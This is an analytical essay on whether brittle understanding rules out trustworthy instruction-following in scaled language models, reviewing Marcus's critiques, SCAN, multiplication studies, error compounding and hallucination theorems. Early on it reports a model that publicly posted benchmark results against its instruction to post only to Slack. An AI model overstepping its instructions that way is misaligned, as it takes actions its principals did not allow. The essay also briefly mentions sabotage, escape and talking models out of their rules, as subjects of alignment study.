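# Does brittle language understanding rule out trustworthy instruction-following in scaled neural networks?

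## The claim that brittle understanding rules out trust

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer requests. Developers have made these models more capable largely by scaling, or using larger networks, more training data and more computation. Many companies now run them as agents, which work through tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. People steer these agents mostly with instructions in ordinary language. Some critics, the best known being the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue that the models understand such instructions only superficially and fail in ways nobody can predict, and that no amount of further scaling will produce a system people can trust with a goal.

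The complaint typically rests on cases where a model does something difficult and then fails at something easy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that made a significant improvement on a public benchmark for training small language models. The model then followed the benchmark's rule about submitting results publicly, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat tool.

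Most people would find the research hard and the instruction trivial. Why the model went wrong is less clear. It had two sets of instructions in front of it, and they conflicted. Perhaps it had no firm grasp of which one outranked the other. Or perhaps its grasp was fine, and training had left it with a strong push to finish the job in the way the benchmark defines finishing. OpenAI files the incident under persistence, the same trait that lets the model keep working on a problem for a long time. The critics' argument needs the explanation from weak comprehension, and it goes roughly like this:

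1. Scaled networks learn regularities on the surface of their training data, and do not learn what the words stand for.
2. Their grasp of an instruction is therefore brittle: it holds near familiar cases and can collapse after a change that should not matter.
3. Brittle systems fail where the people who rely on them do not expect it.
4. People can trust a system with a goal only if they can foresee its failures or put a limit on the damage.
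5. More scale widens the range of tasks a network handles but leaves the brittleness in place.
6. So people cannot trust scaled networks with goals, however large the networks become.

The six steps are a reconstruction, but Marcus made a similar argument in *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) is hopeless without the capacity to follow rules, and that language models lack that capacity. His example was o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could explain the rules of chess but struggled to follow them. He concluded that society should perhaps pause the rollout of such systems in safety-critical work "unless and until" they follow rules much more reliably, a much milder conclusion than step 6.

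Weak systems fail predictably, but brittleness starts to surprise people once a system is good enough that they stop checking it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives addition as an example. Early models were known to fail at sums like 20 + 183, and nobody used them as calculators. A few generations later, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more and people began to rely on them, but then a model would fail at "Add 3913 and 92". These models date from 2023 or earlier, so this particular failure is out of date, but the argument depends on the general mechanism.

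The demand that failures be foreseeable or limited comes from engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control judge a system, and found that average success is only part of it. Regulators in those fields also want the same behaviour on every run and an explicit limit on disasters; the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By that standard, a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. But step 4 requires only that failures be foreseeable or limited, so people might reasonably use a network whose mistakes they cannot foresee if something outside it limits the damage. In that case, the conclusion holds for the network alone but may not hold for the product that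 contains it.

### How a model learns to follow instructions

In the first stage of training, developers feed the network text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After training on a trillion tokens or more, the model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to do what anyone asks. Given a request for a recipe, it may well continue with more requests for recipes.

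Instruction tuning is the usual remedy. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the network on them. Most then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. More recently, developers have also rewarded models for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Zhou and colleagues call the growth in size, data and computation "scaling up" and the later tuning "shaping up". The distinction is useful because people who say that scale will or won't solve a problem often don't make clear whether they include shaping.

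Sheth, Pallagani and Roy (2024), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI*, argue that instruction tuning does not fully fix the mismatch between predicting words and doing what users want. They say that good instructions are scarce and not very varied, and that tuning helps mostly on tasks that are heavily represented in the tuning data. In their view, the model learns surface patterns and styles of response without grasping the task. Their main evidence is a travel-planning test on which GPT-4 produced a plan that met all the constraints for 0.6% of the instructions, and every other model for none. They prefer a system in which a symbolic planner breaks an instruction into steps, an executor keeps explicit track of what has happened, and a language model translates between them.

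That 0.6% shows how badly a model of that generation handled long lists of constraints, but it doesn't show that surface learning was the cause. Sheth and colleagues cite other work for that claim and don't test it themselves. They illustrate their alternative with a worked example, a ten-day tour of Japan in cherry blossom season, which contains the kind of error they criticize. The itinerary includes tickets for the Gion Matsuri parade in Kyoto on 4 April, but Gion Matsuri takes place in July.

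We can't settle the question from the training procedure, because it rewards whatever produces correct predictions. Shallow cues may be enough for that, or good prediction may at some point require a working model of what the text is about.

### Two senses of understanding

The claim depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word in two senses. In the behavioural sense, a system understands an instruction if it does the right thing wherever the instruction applies, in new wordings and situations as well as familiar ones. In the representational sense, it understands if something inside it stands for the things the instruction is about and helps produce the response. Altered puzzles, reworded requests and repeated runs give evidence about behaviour, as do the records of agents at work. Only research that reads or alters a network's internal activity gives direct evidence about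 representation.

In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann in Communications of the ACM, Marcus argues that language models will not reliably obey "don't lie" or "don't hallucinate" because they have no abstract principle to apply. He says they approximate the function of how humans use language, which is different from learning it. He borrows a distinction from philosophy between the extension of "even number", which is the list of all even numbers, and its intension, which is the abstract meaning. Networks, on his account, work only with extensions, and he cites a 1998 experiment in which small networks trained on even numbers failed on odd ones. He also says the models have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat, which is why they put absurd steps into river-crossing puzzles.

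I̶t is the last step that looks weakest.

A system can fail to follow the instruction "Don't lie" because it has no representation of lying. It can also fail because it has that representation but no information that the sentence it is producing is false, or because it has both but training rewarded confident answers anyway. Marcus's reasoning covers only the first case. A model that hallucinates after being told not to has failed in the behavioural sense, but the failure alone doesn't show which of these was the cause. Passing a test is also inconclusive, since a model can pass by using a shortcut that fails on the next test.

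Trust ultimately depends on how a system behaves. Representation matters because nobody can test every situation, and if the system has the relevant concept, that is some reason to expect it to behave correctly in untested ones.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, ask for much more than concepts. Doug Lenat led the development of Cyc, which combines hand-written common-sense knowledge with a reasoning engine. He and Marcus call language models untrustworthy, citing a case in which ChatGPT supported an answer to a physician with a journal article that did not exist. They call the models unstable because performance on tasks such as telling prime numbers from composite ones changed from month to month. They also call them brittle, since ChatGPT stated that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he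 dies during it. Lenat and Marcus attribute these problems to a lack of knowledge, reasoning and world models.

They go on to list sixteen things a trustworthy general AI needs:

- explanation of its answers, with sources;
- deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation;
- a theory of mind, meaning a model of what other people know and want;
- fluency with quantifiers ("every Swede has a king" against "every Swede has a mother") and with nested hopes, beliefs and plans;
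- readiness to revise conclusions, to weigh arguments for and against, and to keep contexts apart;
- knowledge of its own knowledge;
- explicit ethics;
- enough speed, enough command of language and of the physical world, and broad and deep knowledge.

Some of these matter directly for following instructions. Theory of mind includes judging when a vague request calls for a clarifying question. Handling context includes working out why someone is asking and what they will do with the answer. A system's knowledge of what it knows matters most for step 4, because a system that knows its limits can warn people before it fails.

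Still, the list only specifies sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy system should have. Lenat and Marcus say language models have breadth and speed but fall short on most of the others. They don't show that a network could never acquire these, or that a system with all sixteen would deserve trust. Their examples are also anecdotes from 2023 chatbots.

### How strong the claim is

"Nobody can trust language models" can mean at least three things:

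- Today's models are unreliable.
- Scale alone will not fix it, so developers will have to add something else.
- No amount of scale could fix it, because the limit lies in the kind of system.

Hardly anyone disputes that today's models are unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had improved much more. Optimists such as the computer scientist Boaz Barak also accept that current models are unreliable. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he believes that people can build AIs that follow the words and intent of instructions, but in the discussion under Marcus's LessWrong post he compared current models to employees who might, with some small probability, do something completely crazy.

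Many people, including some with no stake in symbolic AI, think scale alone will not fix this brittleness. Zhou and colleagues found that larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers but still had no range of easy questions on which they made no mistakes. They call for a fundamental shift in design. Rabanser and colleagues write that reliability may need targeted attention beyond scaling. Lenat, Marcus, and Sheth and his co-authors want to combine neural networks with explicit rules.

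But neither group of reliability researchers concludes that trust is impossible. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as something engineers can measure and target. In their results, calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success) and compliance with constraints improved noticeably, while consistency from run to run barely changed. They take the improvements as a sign that developers optimised for those two measures. If developers can improve parts of reliability by working on them, that counts against a ceiling fixed by the nature of the network, though it doesn't show how far reliability can improve.

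The impossibility claim comes mainly from Marcus, but he doesn't hold it consistently. In *Math is hard* (2023), he wrote that models don't truly understand multiplication however much data they train on. The journalist Felix Stephan, in *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“*, summarises Marcus's position as the view that language models have technical limits they will never cross, whatever the quantity of data. Marcus told a conference in December 2025 that "you can't really align them", as reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Yet in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he calls the models "never trustworthy" and then writes that the industry must either find a way to make them more reliable or start over. He would be unlikely to offer the first option if he were convinced it was impossible.

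Marcus's evidence for the strongest version is also thin. The multiplication essay discusses a single network of 2 billion parameters, small even then, that trained on 50 million arithmetic examples and still got many products wrong. Those errors can't establish a claim about every possible network, which would need a theorem or a mechanism. A commenter under the LessWrong post asked him either to write "present LLMs", if that is what he means, or to argue that better training and larger context windows could never help. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus names other sceptics, including Subbarao Kambhampati, Judea Pearl, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun. He cites them for their doubts about reasoning and the road to general intelligence, but a system can fall far short of general intelligence and still follow instructions, as a route planner does.

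The optimists have not proved their side either. Barak says in his essay that he will not defend his belief there. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, restated in February 2026 his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter less than computing power, data and length of training. That hypothesis is about capability and could be right even if reliability lags.

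"Scale" has meanwhile become harder to define. In a November 2026 interview that Infobae describes, Marcus complained that companies no longer merely enlarge their models. He says that since late 2023 they have also wrapped them in conventional code, which he counts as neurosymbolic AI that nobody will admit to using. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has more than 500,000 lines of such code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an action and the program carries it out.

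Marcus has a point about the marketing, but it makes his own claim harder to test. He can credit the wrapping when a wrapped model follows its instructions and blame the network when the model breaks them. He does not promise that hybrids are enough, though. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the approach a starting point, not a panacea, and says that Claude Code is impressive but still makes plenty of mistakes.

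### Why alignment depends on it

Developers mostly try to make an AI system do what people tell it, though they could instead try to give it good values and leave it to act on them. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that with instruction-following, developers don't have to specify human values precisely, and the system can help people correct its mistakes. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he says instruction-following is the main alignment target in practice and will likely remain so until the first real general AI.

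A system directed this way is only as safe as its reading of its instructions, including the safety instructions. The same network processes "Ask before deleting anything" and the request to tidy up the database, so if it misreads one kind of sentence in an unfamiliar setting, it may misread the other. In *LLMs: Dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous*, Marcus argues that Anthropic's Claude doesn't really understand the prohibitions its makers write into its standing instructions, since users can talk it out of following them.

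The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that an AI need not understand instructions perfectly to follow them safely. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he argues that safe instruction-following tolerates far more error than building a system whose own long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue to the limit. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* he adds that sabotage, escape from human control and attempts to take over the world flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions, so even a system with fairly crude understanding ought to recognise them as out of bounds. This seems right for such flagrant cases, but it helps less with errors like posting to the wrong place or deleting the wrong file, where the harm depends on a detail of the request.

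A system can also read an instruction correctly and not act on it. In a reply to Marcus on LessWrong, one writer was more worried about a system that can follow rules perfectly well but has no motive to follow ours. Rabanser and colleagues say their own measurements have a similar limit, because an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. The systems could therefore still be unsafe even if the critics are wrong about understanding.

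In the same LessWrong discussion, Barak worried that improving models would enter an "uncanny valley" of alignment. He expects failures to become rare enough to tempt people into handing over sensitive work, while nobody can bring the remaining probability of failure close to zero.

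## What theory says about generalisation and unavoidable error

In 1998, Marcus proposed a mechanism that would support the impossibility claim. Other researchers later added an argument about how small errors accumulate and several theorems about falsehoods that language models supposedly can't avoid. These arguments are better evidence than a list of chatbot mistakes because each rests on definite assumptions, and we can check whether current models meet them.

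### The network that could not copy a 1

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) asked whether the simple neural networks then popular in psychology could explain how people extend a rule to unfamiliar cases. He used a very simple rule, the identity function f(x) = x, whose output is a copy of its input. His networks had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, with each input unit holding one digit of a binary number. A network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs learned to copy them. Marcus then trained a network only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. When given an odd number, this network changed the final 1 to a 0.

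*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, has a four-digit version that is easier to follow. The training examples pair 1010 with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and so on. People who see these examples expect 1111 to give 1111. The network generally gives 1110, and likewise turns 1011 into 1010.

The reason lies in the training algorithm, backpropagation, which adjusts each connection a little after every example. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*, the rule is

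change in weight = learning rate × error signal at *j* × activation of *a*

The input unit for the last digit is 0 throughout training, so this product is 0 for every connection that leaves it, and those connections keep their random initial values. The error signal at output unit *j* depends only on the target and actual output at *j*. The last output unit's target is always 0, so training drives it towards 0 even though the units next to it have learned to copy. The output units share the hidden layer, but each has to learn its own mapping from that layer. In effect, copying a four-digit number is four separate problems, and the examples for the last one are all consistent with "always write 0".

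Marcus calls this training independence. The failure remained when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the number of hidden layers. Familiarity with the digit didn't help either. When he trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then taught it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers, it failed to reverse the odd ones.

The network's answer is defensible, because a final 1 never occurs in the training data, and Marcus himself calls the response a reasonable induction. He argues that people make a different one. He defines the training space as all inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training, such as "0 in the last place". These networks can often generalise inside that space (roughly, interpolation), but they can't generalise rules like identity outside it (extrapolation). In his interview with Hoffmann,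 he presents the result as an early case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on.

Even in 1998, the reach of Marcus's claim depended on how the designer encoded the input. Marcus shows that if a single unit holds the whole number as its activation, and one linear connection leads to the output, the network can copy any number, because it has only one weight to learn and the right value is 1. He counts such a network as an implementation of a symbolic rule, which is reasonable in psychology but makes no difference to an engineer. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the even-and-odd task with a convolutional network, which slides the same filter along the digits and so uses the same weights at every position. That network generalised to inputs of any size. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proved a broader version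 of Marcus's claim, covering deep networks trained by backpropagation, but the proof also depends on the encoding. If every symbol has its own unit, the learner can't generalise to new symbols, whereas an encoding that spreads each symbol over several units allows partial success.

*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) questions whether the task is as neutral as it looks. People find it easy because they readily notice the match between input and output. But a network that takes in pictures of digits and outputs categories has different numbers of input and output units, and there is no unique identity function for it to discover.

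A more suitable encoding doesn't always help the network generalise, though. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks that learned to reproduce single numbers between −5 and 5 and were then tested on numbers between −20 and 20. Each result was an average over 100 trained networks. With every nonlinear type of unit, the error grew steeply outside the trained range, although many of the architectures could in theory have represented the function perfectly.

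Almost all current language models are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text. A transformer can therefore use what it learns about copying the third digit to copy the tenth, so the 1998 proof doesn't apply in its original form. In another of Marcus's examples, a network trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" could not complete "a blicket is a". That network had a separate unit for each word, so the connections for "blicket" were untrained. This example doesn't directly apply to modern models either, because they split an unfamiliar word into pieces that appeared many times in their training data.

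In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus still described networks as good at memorising examples and interpolating between nearby points, but poor at going beyond them. This may well hold for transformers too, but for them it is no longer a theorem. The limits of the training space were obvious in the 1998 experiment, whereas nobody can say in advance which instructions fall outside it for a model trained on trillions of tokens. This weakens the claim that the model must fail on some particular instruction. It also partly supports the critics, because failures are hard to predict when nobody can locate the limits of a model's competence.

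### Familiar words in new arrangements

Marcus was building on an argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), who observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that people who can understand one sentence can also understand closely related ones. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised an enormous phrase book might, because they could learn any phrase in it without learning the rest.

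Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. They explain it by saying that sentences have constituents. The two sentences contain the same parts in different places, so anyone who knows the parts and the pattern can understand both. They argue that thought works the same way, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They conclude that the mental representations behind the two thoughts must also be made of the same parts.

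This matters for instructions because an assistant that can carry out "copy the archive over the backup" should also understand "copy the backup over the archive" and not confuse the two.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is narrower than people sometimes suppose. They grant that a network can implement a classical symbol-processing machine, but object that nothing about a network as such makes it systematic. A network could be wired to handle one sentence and not its rearrangement, so if it handles both, that is because of its particular wiring or training. This objection is serious if you want the architecture to guarantee systematicity, but if you would settle for good evidence that training has produced it, you need a test.

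*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", and the network has to turn each into a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, the standard design for language before transformers. When they randomly split the commands into 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best version got 99.8% of the new commands right. The network they chose as best overall got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands.

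The networks did much worse when the training set systematically left something out. In one test, they were trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best version got 20.8% right. In another, the training set included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but "jump" only on its own. The best version then got 1.2% right on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice".

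The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" went far better, at 90.3%. Lake and Baroni think this is because the left-turn action appears throughout the training data as part of other commands, such as "walk left", while the jump action appears only with the bare word. Their main network could still carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It's hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one. This is probably the clearest small-scale example of what critics mean by brittleness, which is a high average score with failures on inputs that nobody would think to test.

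The networks could learn to combine "jump", however. With 8 combined examples in the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The ability came gradually with more data, whereas a learner with a rule would have had it all at once. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which reviews the follow-up work, convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones on SCAN but made unsystematic errors, which suggests they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules either.

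Lake and Baroni later largely overturned one of their own results. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they took a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and changed only how they trained it. They replaced the usual single fixed task with a stream of 100,000 miniature tasks, each with its own invented words and rules. In each task, the network had to use a few examples to interpret new combinations. This gave it practice at learning, which is called meta-learning. For the SCAN tests, they used a simpler variant that kept swapping the meanings of the words. The new training reduced the same architecture's error rate on the "jump" combinations from 99.27% to 0.22%.

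They also tested 25 people on an invented language, and their answers matched the strictly rule-based ones 80.7% of the time. The meta-trained network scored 82.4% when its answers were sampled with some randomness, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake. These results support two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn: that human understanding is less rule-like than they supposed, and that better networks could be more systematic.

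They don't remove the problem of distribution shift, though. The meta-trained network got every item wrong on SCAN's test of longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni explain that their method works when the new task resembles the tasks the network practised on, even if the test items are new. The training widens the range of generalisation, but doesn't by itself extend it to kinds the network never practised.

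Training a large language model may work like this kind of practice. Text is full of definitions, invented names and notations that are explained once and then used, and a model that predicts such text well has to pick up new meanings from context. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a related experiment in which a network, after meta-learning, inferred rules from examples in its input and combined them on tasks it had not met. But these were small networks on artificial tasks. Lake and Baroni's own preliminary tests of GPT-4 suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for it, or at least an open question, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The small-network results still show that a standard neural network can behave systematically without added symbolic machinery, so failure on a test like SCAN can't by itself establish a limit on the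 architecture.

### Long multiplication

SCAN tests whether a network can recombine words. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger language models could combine steps of reasoning. They used multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking any two adjacent numbers. They drew each problem as a graph in which every node is an intermediate result, such as a one-digit product or a carry. They could then measure the problem's depth (the length of the longest chain of dependent steps) and width (roughly, how many results the solver has to keep track of at once).

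ChatGPT got 55% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers, and separately on questions with the full working written out. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Because networks sometimes begin to generalise late, they also kept training long after the model had mastered its examples. This cost $50,000 for the version without working and did not help the model solve larger problems.

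Dziri and colleagues also found a reason why the models often got part of a multiplication answer right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can work out that 347 × 612 ends in 4 from 7 × 2 alone. The leading digits of the product also correlate strongly with the leading digits of the inputs. They calculated in advance which shortcuts the task offered, and found that the models had learned them. More generally, they argue that the models match parts of a problem to parts of problems in their training data, and don't learn a procedure that works for problems of any size.

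This is the section's best support for step 1 of the critics' argument, the claim about surface regularities. It comes from a designed experiment, and predictions based on its explanation came true. But the evidence covers only three models, all from 2023 or earlier, and only one of them received the extra training. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of reasoning by rewarding correct results, and they let models use a calculator or a program for arithmetic. Both settings differ somewhat from the experiment's. The 59% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, and later improvement doesn't show that they now have a fully general procedure. Dziri and colleagues say transformers could be limited "out-of-the-box", and they suggest combining them with planning modules or methods that refine a first answer.

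### How small errors add up

Their other argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on any one model. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, every step has to be right, and the system gets each step wrong with probability *e*. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − *e*. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

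If a system errs at each step with independent probability *e*, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the system fails at nearly two thirds of such tasks. For any fixed *e* above zero, the chance of success goes to zero as the task gets longer. Dziri and colleagues prove a similar result for abstract problems that include long multiplication.

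| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table is simple arithmetic, but it shows that the formula can support either side of the debate. When the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the system can handle tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success, and the formula sets no limit on this. It becomes an argument against scaling only if we add that scaling can't keep reducing *e*, which is an empirical claim and the point in dispute. Measurements of how long a task models can complete are relevant to that claim, and they belong with the trends from 2023 to 2026.

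Independence is a doubtful assumption. Errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are hard for a given model throughout and others are easy throughout. Suppose half of all 100-step tasks have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but the overall success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^100, or about 57%. In general, if the error rate differs between tasks but stays constant within each, applying the formula to the average underestimates the success rate. But the error rate might also rise during a task, perhaps because a long history of actions makes the model more likely to lose track of an early instruction. The model would then do worse on long tasks than its performance on short ones suggests.

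The other assumption is that nobody corrects mistakes. That's about right for long multiplication done in one pass, where one bad carry spoils the answer. But a programmer who makes an error typically sees a test fail and fixes it. If the system catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors in time, its effective error rate per step is *e*(1 − *c*). Repairing nine in ten errors cuts the rate from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

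Correction works best when something outside the model, such as a failed code test, shows that a step has gone wrong. A misread instruction is harder to catch. If a model takes "archive the old files" to mean "delete the old files", it is likely to check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. Some errors also can't be undone once somebody notices them. So the argument that errors compound is weak for tasks with good feedback and reversible steps, and stronger when the model has misunderstood the goal, which is the case the critics care about.

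### Proofs that falsehoods are unavoidable

Since 2024, several papers have offered proofs about hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli treat a language model as a computable function that answers every question, and the truth as another computable function. By their definition, a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the true one.

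The proof is a diagonal argument, a standard technique in the theory of computation. We list all possible questions and all the models in some class that a program can enumerate. We then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 is one that model 1 doesn't give, the answer to question 2 is one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Every model in the class is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

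The theorem is correct, but it gives us little reason to distrust language models in particular. The proof works by fixing the models first and then defining the correct answers to contradict them. Nothing suggests that the correct answers to questions people actually ask are determined this way. The proof also uses no fact about neural networks, so it applies equally to a symbolic reasoner like Lenat's Cyc, a neurosymbolic hybrid, or any other program that always returns an answer. If it ruled out trust in language models, it would also rule out trust in the alternatives that critics prefer. The theorem's definition of hallucination also includes a reply of "I don't know" whenever the true answer is something else, which is not what most people mean by the word.

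Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) is more informative because it gives a rate. It concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from anything else, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training data contain only true statements. By an old statistical result, the share of observations whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn from the same source will be new. If 20% of the lunch reports in the data describe a lunch that is mentioned only once, about 20% of future reports will describe lunches the data don't mention.

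In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in the source about that often. A calibrated model therefore has to put roughly 20% of its probability on lunches that were not in its training data. Most of that 20% goes to falsehoods, because the model cannot tell the true lunches from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. The theorem states that, with high probability, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. It assumes that false candidates greatly outnumber true ones and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

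Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't cover every kind of error. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the titles of publications, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that errors like the invented journal article Lenat and Marcus held against ChatGPT are inevitable. A model can also avoid the bound by being miscalibrated in their sense, for example by never producing statements about lunches.

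A follow-up by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), explains why models don't escape in this way more often. Its first half considers using a model's own probabilities to separate valid statements from plausible errors in an even mixture of the two. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, again minus terms for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid statements to errors. If the data give no way to recognise a false birthday, a calibrated model will produce false birthdays. This result applies to a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training.

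The second half is about what happens afterwards, and it needs hardly any mathematics. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is always the better policy. Developers who select for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess. The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

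*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

Most of those researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in hallucination being fixable, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. They also say that hallucination isn't inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because such a system isn't calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count a refusal to answer as an error.

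### Whether some error rules out trust

Even if every useful language model will make some errors, some models may still be trustworthy. Marcus made a similar point in defence of networks in a footnote to the 1998 article. Some critics had objected that a network could represent the identity function for only a finite set of items, and he replied that the same is true of any finite system. A computer program that stores numbers up to 2^64 can't copy 2^64 + 1, and people have finite resources too, so limits of this kind can't help us choose between theories. People also make errors. Those in Lake and Baroni's experiment departed from the strict rule about a fifth of the time on a task that used only a few invented words. We still trust people with instructions, partly because we have a fair idea of when they go wrong and partly because other people check their work.

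Even the aviation target described earlier allows for some catastrophic errors. Step 4 of the critics' argument requires failures to be foreseeable or limited, and a proof that the error rate is above zero has no bearing on either condition. If anything, Kalai and Vempala's theorem makes failures easier to foresee, because it identifies a class of statements (rare, arbitrary facts) that deserve suspicion.

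The hallucination theorems are about making false statements, which is different from disobeying instructions. A model could get thousands of birthdays wrong and still never delete a file without permission. The theorems are relevant to instructions mainly when following one depends on a fact the model doesn't have, as with "don't state anything false".

Abstention carries over more directly. For an agent, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to stop and ask, and the same calculation determines when. If a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should go ahead only when it is more than 75% sure of what the user wants. An agent that asks about everything is safe but nearly useless. Abstention also works only if the model's confidence is lower when it has misunderstood. Lake and Baroni found that, for almost every error on the longer commands, the SCAN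 network had assigned its wrong answer a higher probability than the correct sequence. A rule to stop whenever the network gave a different answer a higher probability would not have caught those errors.

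## Single striking failures and what became of them

Theory doesn't settle which instructions a large model will get wrong, so critics have mostly argued from examples of absurd answers to easy questions. These examples are useful partly because anyone can put the same questions to a later model, and several people have.

### Everyday questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had failed. GPT-2 only continued text, so the prompts were unfinished sentences. In one, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole".

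GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, came out later that year and got many of these right. In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new set of failures in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation was "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds that his suit is stained, and in GPT-3's continuation he goes to court in a bathing suit.

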